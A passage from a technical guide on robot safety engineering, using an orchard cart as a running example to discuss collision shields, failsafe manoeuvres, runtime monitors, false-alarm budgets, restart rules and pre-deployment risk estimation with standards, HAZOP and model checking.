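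Agarwal's shield encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it, and a depth camera supplies the shape of a sixth ellipsoid around it. The shield then tracks the object's movement in the images and solves a quadratic program with one inequality for each part of the arm.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm from everything the sensors can see. The software divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. This function serves as the barrier, so nobody has to name the obstacles or describe their shapes.

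| Test | Collisions | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation, moving objects | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm, moving objects | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 | Not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation, stationary objects | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

The two simulations use different definitions of a collision. Agarwal counts any movement of the object by more than 1 mm. If only contact between the arm and the object counts, the rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their shield on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The arm finished two tasks without the barrier function reaching zero, but they reported no collision rate for this demonstration. All these tests took place at a table.

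Accurate tracking matters even at this small scale. In simulations where the object moved 300 mm, Agarwal's shield had collisions in 30.3% of runs when it used only the object's starting position, and in 22.4% when it tracked the movement. The rate was still 18.4% when the shield had the object's exact shape and position, so better sensors alone would not have prevented every collision. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the wrong name and the shield protected a different object.

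The shield also has to account for the robot's load. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object in the gripper out of the calculation, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. If crates stick out 20 cm over the side of the orchard cart, the shield has to treat the cart as 20 cm wider on that side.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A shield's proof has the form "if these assumptions hold, the robot will not hit anyone". Most of the remaining risk is that the assumptions are false. Suppose the cart's shield never makes a mistake about anyone its detector has found. As before, the cart meets 50 pickers an hour, or about two per row, and the detector misses one in a thousand. If one in a hundred missed pickers is standing where the cart will drive, the cart hits someone once in 100,000 encounters. Even with a better proof, it would cause 100 collisions with people over five million rows,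 when the specification allows one.

The shield should not depend on the same camera and detector as the policy, because both would then miss the same people. A separate scanner gives the shield some chance of correcting the policy's mistakes.

Parts of the shield's software can also hide people. Wilkinson and colleagues discard sensor readings very close to the arm's surface so that the arm does not try to avoid itself, which they note is harmless only if no obstacle starts inside that zone. On the cart, somebody pulling twigs out of a wheel would start there. Their software also removes readings around the object the arm is about to pick up, because otherwise the barrier would keep the gripper away from it. A crate-loading robot that did the same could miss a picker's hand resting on the crate. The lockout and deliberate restart required during cleaning have to protect the person at the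 wheel, and a separate hand sensor could protect the picker.

The proof also does not cover harms that its equations omit. A barrier function for collisions does not prevent a stack of crates from falling, a hand from being drawn into the gap between wheel and frame, or a branch from whipping back. For each hazard in the risk assessment, the specification should state whether the shield, a guard, a procedure or nothing protects people from it.

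### When stopping is unsafe

Most shields treat a stopped robot as safe. Under the rule from Mootz and colleagues, a stopped robot is safe only if it can stay stopped without a failure. Sometimes it can't, or standing there creates a new danger.

The cart cannot stop on a wet slope that is too steep for its brakes, so no action that leads onto the slope is recoverable. The shield has to block any such action while the cart is still on flatter ground, which requires a map of gradients or a sensor that measures the slope ahead.

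Stopping can be dangerous when the cart is crossing a farm track. Suppose the cart is 2 m long and the track is 4 m wide. At top speed the cart takes four seconds to clear the track, and a tractor at 25 km/h covers 28 m in that time. If the shield stops the cart halfway across because a picker has appeared 5 m ahead, the cart will be in the tractor's path. Before the cart enters the track, the shield should check that the track is clear in both directions and that there is room beyond it. If a picker then blocks the way, the cart must still stop, because people rank first, and it should warn approaching drivers and leave the track as soon as it can.

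A stop may also prolong a harm that has already begun. If a four-wheeled 400 kg cart stops with one wheel on a picker's foot, about 100 kg stays on the foot. Thumm and colleagues face the same problem with clamped hands. Their energy limits cover only the first impact, so they add a separate reaction that starts within a tenth of a second to limit the lasting pressure.

| Situation | What a plain stop would cause | Failsafe manoeuvre |
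|---|---|---|
| Level ground with good grip | Usually nothing | Brake fully and stay stopped |
| Wet slope steeper than 7.7% | The cart slides on | None that works; refuse to enter |
| Crossing a farm track | A vehicle may hit the cart | Finish crossing if the way ahead is clear, otherwise stop and warn |
| Wheel on somebody's foot | The weight stays on the foot | Stop, then roll back slowly if nobody is behind |
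| Arm holding a crate in the air | The crate may fall if the power goes off | Lock the joints, keep the grip, and lower the crate once the space below is clear |

Any manoeuvre other than braking needs its own check. A cart rolling back off someone's foot could crush a person crouching behind it, so the shield must compute where people could reach behind the cart as well as in front. If the shield has several manoeuvres available, it can accept a plan when at least one of them would be safe, which reduces needless stops. But each extra manoeuvre adds code and tests, which erodes the shield's main advantage, its simplicity. For the cart, braking, rolling back and finishing a crossing are probably enough.

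The emergency stop bypasses all these choices, so the cart needs brakes that engage when the power goes off. An arm needs the same kind of brakes in its joints.

### The cost of refusing safe actions

A shield can prevent every collision by refusing every action. Mootz and colleagues measured how close latent filters come to refusing everything. They start from the premise that a filter can distinguish only the situations that the latent state distinguishes. Suppose 40 recordings in which the cart could safely continue produce nearly the same latent state as one in which a picker was crouching behind a crate. A filter that treats these states alike must refuse the 40 safe cases to catch the unsafe one.

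They group similar recorded situations and actions, and define the overlap as the share of safe cases that fall into a group with at least one unsafe case. They prove that a filter with one answer per group must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every unsafe one in the data. A trained classifier can do better by distinguishing between cases in the same group, but the overlap still shows which kinds of latent state make classification hard.

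Their experiment used a simulated ball that had to roll through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. They calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. When a filter blocked an action, the ball braked.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
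| World model trained partly on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of runs ended in a contact, compared with 7% with the separate network. The world model's latent state contained very little information about the block, even though it was clearly visible in the images, because training had only rewarded predicting the next latent state and the ball's movement.

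The first filter was both too cautious and too lax. It met its overall limit of 2% because walls caused most of the danger, but it accepted 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe. A cart's filter could likewise meet its limit by recognising tree trunks but still let the cart drive at one in seven crouching pickers. The specification should therefore set a limit for each kind of hazard, and the tests should report results for each kind.

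Stricter limits make the filters refuse even more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues reduced the share of unsafe actions accepted from 2% to 0.2%, the filter with the separate network refused 28% of safe actions, and the one based on the world model refused 67%. For people, the cart needs a miss rate far below 0.2%. These results come from one simulated maze, so the percentages will differ in an orchard, but the trade-off will remain.

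In tests, shields also kept robot arms from finishing some tasks. In Agarwal's simulations with stationary objects, the share of runs that avoided the object but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the shield covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. In one of Wilkinson and colleagues' four groups of tasks, completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. The policy kept reaching for an object that the shield prevented it from touching. With an older shield that protected only the gripper, the arm completed more tasks overall, 68.1% compared with 55.5%, but had three times as many collisions.

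This problem arises partly because the policy receives no information about the corrections. Agarwal suggests feeding them back to the policy so that it can plan another route. Until that works, the cart should count refusals and, after several in a row, stop and call somebody instead of repeating the attempt.

The manufacturer should also have people review recordings of the cart's stops to measure how many were unnecessary. If too many were, the manufacturer can use a latent state that distinguishes pickers from crates, give the cart a better view of the row, or have fewer people in the row while the cart passes. Relaxing the limit for people would also reduce the number of stops, but it would put the pickers at greater risk.

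## Detecting at run time that the robot's assumptions have failed

The orchard cart's shield assumes that the brakes achieve 0.75 m/s² on wet grass, that the detector finds a picker 6.75 m away, and that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. If the grass turns to mud, the shield keeps approving commands that its proof no longer covers. A runtime monitor checks such assumptions while the cart works, so that the cart can slow down or stop before it needs the safety margin it has lost. Monitors differ in what they measure, and each kind misses some failures.

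| What the monitor watches | Example on the cart | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written temporal rules | The brakes slow the cart less than the specification assumes | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Sensor health and visibility | Mud covers the camera, or fog shortens its view | A picker behind leaves, in front of a clean camera |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The farmer has hung hail nets over the row | Mistakes in familiar scenes |
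| Policy behaviour | The steering swings from side to side, or the cart stalls | A steady, confident mistake |
| The fallback | The ground ahead is becoming too steep for the brakes | Dangers that the model of the fallback leaves out |

### A written rule and a short trace

An engineer can write the braking assumption in the temporal logic introduced at the start:

□ (full braking begins ⇒ ◇[0, 0.5 s] deceleration ≥ 0.75 m/s²)

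Whenever full braking begins, the deceleration must reach 0.75 m/s² within 0.5 s, which is the time the specification allows for the cart's whole reaction. In the following invented trace, the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 s.

| Time | Full braking begins | Deceleration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | No | 0 m/s² | Rule holds so far |
| 1.0 s | Yes | 0 m/s² | Open |
| 1.1 s | No | 0 m/s² | Open |
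| 1.2 s | No | 0.2 m/s² | Open |
| 1.3 s | No | 0.5 m/s² | Open |
| 1.4 s | No | 0.6 m/s² | Open |
| 1.5 s | No | 0.6 m/s² | Rule broken |

The verdict stays undecided until the 1.5 s limit because the brakes could still take hold before then. The cart's deceleration peaked at 0.6 m/s², which was 0.15 m/s² below the required 0.75 m/s².

With brakes this weak, the protective separation distance at top speed is 7.9 m instead of 6.75 m, so the shield would let the cart come more than a metre too close. After the monitor reports the violation, the cart can restore the margin by slowing to 1.29 m/s or by keeping the longer distance.

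The rule tests nothing until the cart brakes fully, which may not happen for hours. The specification could therefore require a short test stop at the start of each row.

### Blocked sensors and unfamiliar scenes

Simple checks can detect many sensor faults. The cart's software can raise an alarm if the latest image is more than 0.2 s old or if glare has turned a large part of it white. If the manufacturer paints a marker on the bumper, within the camera's view, the software can treat the lens as dirty when it can no longer find the marker. The cart can also measure visibility by the distance at which it still recognises tree trunks, and slow to the speed permitted at that distance. People may be harder to recognise than trunks, so the manufacturer would have to test how well the distance for trunks predicts the distance for people.

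A working camera may also show a scene unlike anything in the training data. Many monitors compare new images with those from earlier successful runs and raise an alarm when the difference is large. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, tested three such monitors on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When Agia changed the size and shape of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three monitors raised an alarm in every successful run.

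Such alarms are unnecessary if the monitor is meant to predict whether the robot will finish its task. They are more useful for the cart's person detector. The manufacturer measured the detector's miss rate in particular conditions, so that figure is unreliable around hail nets, even if the detector still detects the next ten pickers. The cart should slow down in unfamiliar scenes rather than stop, because an orchard changes every week.

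### Erratic and stalled policies

A policy can also fail in scenes that look ordinary. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks for erratic behaviour and for a lack of progress. Many policies predict a series of future actions, carry out the first few and then predict again. Suppose the cart predicts its next two seconds of actions every half second, so that each prediction overlaps the previous one by 1.5 s. If one prediction passes a ladder on the left and the next passes it on the right, such erratic predictions may mean the policy is failing.

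Both routes may be good plans, though, and two single predictions could differ by chance. Sentinel therefore samples many predictions each time and measures the statistical distance *D* between the old and new sets over the shared period. It adds these distances up:

η = Σ D(old predictions, new predictions)

The alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold that about 95% of recorded successful runs stayed below. This conformal calibration limits false alarms to about 5% of runs, but only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes for a similar threshold.

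A cart stuck behind a crate may still make consistent predictions. To catch this, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check from video of the run whether the robot is making progress. One such model took 14 s on average to respond. The cart covers 21 m in that time at top speed, so this check can find a stalled cart but is too slow to protect an approaching picker.

In simulated tasks where the policy mostly stalled or drifted off course, the consistency check alone detected 44% of failures, and the two checks together detected 93%. On a real robot that pushed a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than beforehand, and is not guaranteed to catch them.

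An alarm based only on elapsed time might have done nearly as well. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) re-examined the published data from Sentinel and two other projects. In most of these tests, a run ends when the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. An alarm set to sound late in the run will therefore catch failures and leave successes alone without using any sensor. On the chair task, such a timer scored 0.90 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Sentinel's consistency check scored 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the version, and the vision-language model scored 0.95. With only 20 runs, the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 could be due to chance.

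Anyone can calculate how well a clock could do from the lengths of the runs alone:

best balanced accuracy = ½(1 + D⁺)

Here D⁺ is the largest gap, at any moment, between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have ended. If 94% of the cart's successful rows end within 90 s and no failed row does, an alarm at 90 s scores 0.97. Li and colleagues confirmed the effect with 816 new simulated runs of another policy. The clock scored 0.965 when successful runs ended early, but 0.50, no better than guessing, when every run lasted equally long.

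The cart should still have a timer, because it is a simple way to detect stalls. But a supplier who sells a more sophisticated monitor should show that it outperforms the timer when comparing only runs that are still going at the same moment. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that these visual monitors give useful early warning.

### Collecting evidence against a safety certificate

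A safety certificate can also become invalid during operation. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a function *B(x)* that scores the danger of state *x*. The function must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must have an expected value at the next step that is no higher than its present value. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *B*, so a robot that starts at 0.04 has at most a 4% chance.

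When a neural network learns *B* from data, the condition on its expected value may be false from the beginning, or become false when rain changes the ground. One rise in *B* proves nothing, since a valid certificate allows ups and downs as long as the average does not rise. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence, as if betting against the certificate with a starting stake of M = 1:

1. Before each step, choose a bet λ ≥ 0, using only what has happened so far.
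2. Observe the change δ in *B*.
3. Multiply *M* by 1 + λδ, so that a rise in *B* increases the evidence and a fall reduces it.
4. Raise the alarm if *M* reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability per run.

The bet may not exceed 1/B. Since *B* cannot fall below zero, this keeps *M* from becoming negative.

### Why checking at every step is safe

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate becomes unreliable when repeated until the first alarm. After 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

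The betting method avoids this problem. If the certificate is valid, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so a gambler who starts with €1 will hold at most €1 on average, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching €20, which happens with probability *p*. The average holding is then at least €20*p*, but it cannot exceed €1, so *p* is at most 1/20. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% over the whole run, however often the monitor checks.

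The choice of bets affects only how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate. Suppose *B* falls from 0.20 to 0.04 and then climbs to 0.60. Always betting 1/*B* makes *M* equal to the current value of *B* divided by its starting value, or 0.60/0.20 = 3. A monitor that bets nothing during the fall and 1/*B* during the climb would reach 0.60/0.04 = 15, enough for an alarm at α = 10%.

A real monitor does not know in advance when the climb will start. Cao and colleagues use

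λ = min{ max(S/Q, 0), U, 1/B }

where *S* is the sum of past changes in *B*, *Q* is the sum of their squares, and *U* is a fixed cap. Older changes count for less in both sums. The bet is zero while *B* has mostly been falling and grows once it has been rising steadily.

### Tests of the certificate monitor

Cao and colleagues first tested small simulated systems with α set to 5%. For one valid certificate, the worst of 1,000 starting states produced false alarms in 0.9% of runs. They then disturbed an oscillator from step 100, which made its certificate invalid. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% of them for a monitor that always bet 1/B. None of the disturbed runs became unsafe, though. An alarm shows that the certificate is no longer supported, but it does not predict an accident.

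Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on the vision-language-action policy π0.5, using a simulated robot arm and six kinds of fault. Some faults rotated the arm's movement commands, and one of these also suppressed small commands. The rest pushed the hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. In a third condition, they used data from a few extra runs to correct the policy's commands.

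| Result in 180 runs with faults | No response | Stop at the alarm | Corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left the workspace | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 | 101 |

Stopping prevented most of the exits and rarely ended a run that would have succeeded, because few faulty runs would have. The monitor also raised no alarm in 30 runs without faults. When it missed an exit, the arm had usually left the workspace within two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated. A picker can step out from behind a tree about as quickly, so the cart still needs its shield and scanner.

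The result of 19 unsafe runs depends on a threshold that starts low and rises during the run. This threshold triggers alarms earlier, but it raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 40 runs became unsafe, and with one that required more evidence early on, 65 did.

The guarantee also applies to each run separately. If the cart treats each row as a run and α is 5%, it may average up to ten false alarms in a day of 200 rows. Limiting the chance of any false alarm that day to 5% would require an α of 0.025% per row, so the evidence would have to reach 4,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm.

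The simulator gave the monitor the exact positions of the joints and objects. The cart would have to estimate the positions of pickers and branches from its sensors.

### Whether the fallback would still work

An alarm is useless if the robot can no longer carry out its failsafe manoeuvre. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that a humanoid robot has to reach a stable standing position before anybody can safely switch it off, and that even this can be dangerous near people, on a slippery floor or while the robot is holding something. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a monitor that learns in simulation which states a given stopping routine works from. It can alert an operator while the robot can still stop safely.

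Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built a related monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. The fallback is a separate balancing policy. For each state *x*, the monitor estimates

V(x) = E[ smallest value of *g* over the next 3 s ]

where *g* is zero or less when the robot is upright and nearly still. A low *V* means that the balancing policy can probably recover. The average is over random differences in friction, body mass and sensor noise.

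To learn *V*, the network needs examples near the limit of what the balancing policy can handle. Engineers cannot simply place the simulated robot in random poses, because a foot might start inside the floor and the simulator would then produce nonsense. Feng and colleagues instead repeated the following procedure for 30 rounds, which took about six hours:

1. Run the balancing policy from the known states and train the network on the results.
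2. Train a second network to recognise states that differ from the data.
3. Train an explorer to push and steer the robot into unfamiliar states, avoiding those from which a fall is already nearly certain.
4. Start the balancing policy from the new states and add the results to the data.

While the robot walks, the monitor switches control to the balancing policy if *V* is too high or the state is too unfamiliar. After hard simulated pushes, it correctly identified 89% of the recoverable states, up from 67% in the early rounds. About one in eighteen of the states it labelled recoverable was not, which is a more dangerous error than missing a recoverable state.

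Feng and colleagues then pushed the simulated robot as it walked. They tested a healthy walking policy and one degraded by sensor noise and blackouts.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
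| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy policy, the monitor intervened before every fall, but the robot fell anyway in 8.9% of the runs with the strongest pushes because the balancing policy could not always keep it upright. With the degraded policy, the monitor prevented more falls but intervened in nearly every run, and a robot that needs intervention that often should not be working near people.

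Under the strongest pushes, an average of 0.58 s passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. A bystander who reacted instantly could walk only 0.93 m in that time, so the warning is more useful for making the robot fall gently than for clearing people away. All these figures come from simulation. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 but reported no failure rates for it, and they note that the learned values are not calibrated.

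The cart's fallback is simpler, so its monitor can use a formula instead of a network. The monitor only has to calculate whether the brakes could still hold the cart, given the slope ahead and the result of the latest test stop.

### How many false alarms are too many

A monitor that makes 10 decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour day. If one in 10,000 is a false alarm and each alarm stops the cart, the cart stops needlessly about 29 times a day, or once every 17 minutes. If somebody needs three minutes to inspect and restart it each time, the cart loses nearly an hour and a half a day. Limiting needless stops to one in a five-day week would require a false-alarm rate of one in 1.44 million decisions.

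Five monitors with the same false-alarm rate could cause 144 stops a day. The manufacturer should therefore set one limit on false alarms for the whole cart and divide it among the monitors.

Requiring two alarms in a row would limit false alarms to one in 100 million decisions only if consecutive errors were independent. They seldom are, because low sun can cause a detector to err for several seconds. Waiting for the second decision also adds 0.31 m to the protective separation distance at top speed.

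Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when stopping and restarting a robot arm saves time overall. In simplified form, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate per successful run is

f* = p/(1 − p) × (time saved by stopping a failed run early) / (time lost to a false alarm)

where *p* is the share of runs that fail. In their simulated tasks, even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. With the cart's 192 successful rows a day, that would be four to six false alarms.

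The time lost would differ on a farm, and the calculation doesn't include injuries. The timer for stalled carts can therefore have a high threshold, but the monitors that protect people need a low one.

The limit for those monitors also depends on how people react. Suppose the cart has one real emergency a week and 144 needless stops, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A picker who has walked over to the cart 50 times and found nothing has good reason to expect nothing the next time, and one who is paid by weight loses money on every walk. Pickers then start pressing the restart button without looking, tape over a sensor or ask the farmer to switch the monitor off. Telling them to be careful is unlikely to help while so few alarms are real. The manufacturer has to reduce the needless stops, and should treat a covered sensor as a sign that there are too many.

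### Choosing a response

Many alarms do not require a stop. The cart can slow down when the evidence that an assumption has failed is weak, and stop only when it is stronger. It can also retreat to flat ground while the way back is clear, or ask a person about something its software cannot determine.

Whether a response helps depends on the situation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed simulated runs from many points and tried alternatives. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had a point from which simply continuing would probably have worked. When the arm could also pause, release its object and pull back, the number rose to 34. In other settings, the same manoeuvre made success less likely. The manufacturer should therefore test each response together with the alarm that triggers it.

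| Finding | Response | What must happen before normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene or short view | Slow down to suit the distance at which the cart still finds people | The view stays clear for a set time; the cart then speeds up by itself |
| Ground ahead too steep for the brakes | Retreat to flat ground if nobody is behind, otherwise stop | A supervisor chooses another route |
| Weak brakes | Slow down, leave the row if the way is clear, and stop | A trained person finds the cause and tests the brakes |
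| Stalled or erratic driving | Stop and ask a supervisor | The supervisor checks the surroundings and restarts the cart |
| Blinded sensors | Stop | Somebody cleans them and checks around the cart |
| Contact with a person | Emergency stop, then free anyone who is trapped | A trained person inspects the cart and confirms that everyone is clear |

A request for help should include a recent picture and one specific question, such as "Is the object beside the left wheel a sack?" The cart must stay stopped until it receives an answer. If the picture does not show the object clearly, the supervisor has to send somebody to look.

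### What LeanSafeHRC proves

An error in the code that chooses between these responses could undo the work of every monitor. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote such code in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The program takes in the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anybody is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It sorts the situation into one of four risk levels and chooses the matching action:

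- safe: continue
- warning: reduce speed
- danger: protective stop
- emergency: emergency stop

The proofs show that the program always chooses the mildest action its policy permits for that level, and that it lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the level is "safe". They also show that the same inputs always produce the same result. The proofs apply to the program itself rather than to a separate model of it, and they cover every possible input, whereas tests could cover only some.

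The theorems also hold for every choice of thresholds, even a stopping distance of one centimetre, so they cannot show that the thresholds are safe. They do not cover errors in the inputs, such as a picker the detector missed. Rashid evaluated seven invented situations and has not connected the program to live sensors or a physical robot. The program evaluates each moment separately, so it could not check the braking rule above, which needs half a second of readings.

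This kind of proof would remove one source of error for the cart with modest effort, since the decision logic is short. The manufacturer would have to replace the fixed distances with distances that depend on speed and ground, add the retreat and the request for help, and prove the theorems again.

### Who may restart the cart

Anyone near the cart should be able to stop it, but fewer people should be able to restart it. The cart may resume by itself after a picker has walked out of its way, because its sensors can confirm that the picker has gone. After a stall, a remote supervisor may restart it if the cameras show the whole area around it. After contact, a brake fault or work under the cart, only a trained person at the cart should restart it, after looking underneath and behind it.

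The button that silences an alarm should not also start the wheels. A person may want quiet while helping somebody or cleaning a lens, and a combined button would set the cart moving while they did so. The restart control should be where its user can see the wheels without standing in the cart's path.

If the same alarm returns three times in an hour, the cart should stay stopped until a trained person has found the cause, because a restart may only hide the fault. The cart should log every alarm and every restart, partly because a rising number may mean that it needs retesting. The farmer must not be able to switch off a monitor that protects people. If the monitor stops the cart too often, the manufacturer has to correct it and repeat the risk assessment. Until then, the cart can work in rows that the pickers have left.

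## Estimating the risk before deployment

A runtime monitor provides evidence about the cart only once the cart is in use. Before then, the manufacturer has to estimate how often the cart would hurt somebody in order to decide whether pickers may stand beside it. Engineers usually start by listing the hazards. They then model the dangerous encounters, simulate them, stage them with dummies and then with people, and explain in writing why the results show that the robot is safe enough.

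ISO 18497-4, published in July 2024, is the relevant standard for farm machines. It lists five methods for verifying that a protective measure works as designed.

| Method | What it involves | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looking and listening without special equipment | Can a picker hear the alarm? |
| Measurement | Comparing physical values with limits | Deceleration on wet grass |
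| Test | Running the machine under normal and abnormal conditions | Covering a camera while the cart drives |
| Simulation | Evaluating the machine virtually | A child runs out from between the trees |
| Analysis | Examining the design and the other results, for example with a fault tree | How often would the scanner and the detector both miss somebody? |

For each design requirement in the series, ISO prescribes at least one or two of these methods. Validation then checks whether the tests, simulations and analyses were appropriate, the risk fell as far as intended, the safety functions reached their performance level (PL), and the instructions for users are adequate. The binding clauses don't set a number of trials or an acceptable miss rate, and example test procedures appear only in an informative annex, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify these figures. The standard excludes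 forestry and public roads.

### Listing what could go wrong

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, analysts look for hazards by describing the job step by step and applying a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "late" and "other than", to every step. For each deviation that makes sense, they record the cause, the possible harm and the safeguard. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, combined this procedure with UML, a standard notation for drawing how people and software interact. Analysts can therefore start at the beginning of development, before there is a robot to test. Robot manufacturers have since adopted the method.

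| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart detects a picker | No | A crouching picker stays undetected | A second sensor of a different kind |
| Cart detects a picker | Late | Detection at 3 m on wet grass | At most 0.56 m/s when the view is short |
| Cart identifies an object | Other than | The detector labels a sleeping person as a sack | Treat the object as a person until somebody has checked |
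| Cart restarts after cleaning | Early | A hand is still in the wheel | Lockout and deliberate restart |

The guide words make it harder to skip a step, but the people in the meeting have to list the steps themselves. If none of them has ever cleaned the cart, they may leave out cleaning, so the manufacturer should invite pickers and the person who washes the wheels.

Analysts then rate each hazard for severity and probability and place it in a grid called a risk matrix. Hazards with the worst combinations of ratings need a more precise estimate than a word such as "probable".

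### A model of a dangerous encounter

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* makes such an estimate for the strawberry robot's riskiest situation, in which a worker approaches from the side while the robot changes rows. The robot works at night to control mildew, and its ultraviolet light can injure people's eyes. The hazard analysis had rated the harm as critical, and had rated it as probable that the robot would detect the worker only within 3.6 m, too late to switch off the lamp.

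The research team divided the robot's surroundings into a red zone from 0 to 3 m, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 m, and a green zone beyond 7 m. They counted anyone who entered the red zone as injured. The robot had three layers of protection: lights and sounds to warn people, sensors to detect them, and finally bumpers and emergency stop buttons.

The model consists of three state machines, which are diagrams of the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

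- The person is out of range or in the green, yellow or red zone.
- The robot is driving along a row, changing rows or paused. It spends ten times as long in the rows as between them, and pauses when the detector reports somebody in the green or yellow zone.
- The detector reports nobody, a person in the green zone or a person in the yellow zone.

A shared clock advances all three in steps called ticks, and fixed probabilities determine what happens next at each tick. The team considered three kinds of people. The last column gives the product of the probabilities, which is the chance that an undetected person walks into the red zone without hesitating.

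| Person | Approaches the robot | Enters yellow | Enters red | All three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Less aware of the risk | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 24.5% |
| Aware of the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5% |

These probabilities already include the effect of the warning lights and sounds. The team compared three detector settings. A strong detector recognised a person with probability 0.99 in both zones. An average one did so with probability 0.7 in the yellow zone and 0.4 in the green zone. The third setting represented a broken or missing detector, with probability 0.

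A program called a model checker then calculated the probability of injury. Unlike a simulation, which samples some possible courses of events, a model checker works through all of them. The question it answered was

P = ? [ F (person in red zone ∧ robot changing rows ∧ ticks = t) ]

where F means "at some point". It also confirmed that the three state machines could never block one another.

Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. The average detector cut the risk about tenfold and the strong one about a hundredfold. Greater awareness also helped, but could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level on its own. A developer choosing between better sensors and better warning signs can therefore see, before building anything, that the sensors should come first.

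### Why the hundredfold reduction may not hold

The team assumed all the probabilities rather than measuring them. If a detector is assumed to miss one person in a hundred, a single look will miss a hundredth of the dangerous approaches, so the main result follows largely from that assumption. If the real detector missed 5% of people on a foggy night, a single look would reduce the risk only twentyfold.

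The study equates the two reductions with safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. But the scale that links a SIL to a reduction factor is for safety functions needed no more than about once a year. The cart uses its detector all day, so the hourly failure bands given earlier apply instead. The detector is far outside those bands.

The model also makes a new, independent draw at every tick. A detector that has just missed somebody is no more likely than before to miss the same person again, which is often untrue outdoors. Suppose each look detects 90% of people. If the misses are independent, two looks together detect

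1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%

If the same branch hides a person both times, two looks still detect only 90% of people. In practice, some misses probably repeat and others don't. Suppose branches hide 5% of people from every look, and the detector misses a random 5% of the others each time. One look then detects about 90% of people and two looks detect about 95%, but more looks can't raise the rate above 95%.

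A better model would include a "hidden" state, which lasts until the person or the robot has moved far enough to change the view. The manufacturer could use recordings made in the orchard to estimate how long people stay hidden. Until it has such data, it should also run the model with pessimistic values and check whether it would still choose the same design.

### How well simulation predicts reality

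A simulator can replace some of the assumed probabilities with results from the robot's actual software, but it is hard to know whether these results also hold on a farm. Several recent projects ran the same policies in simulation and on real robot arms, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Rank correlation compares only the order of the policies, while linear correlation also compares the sizes of the differences.

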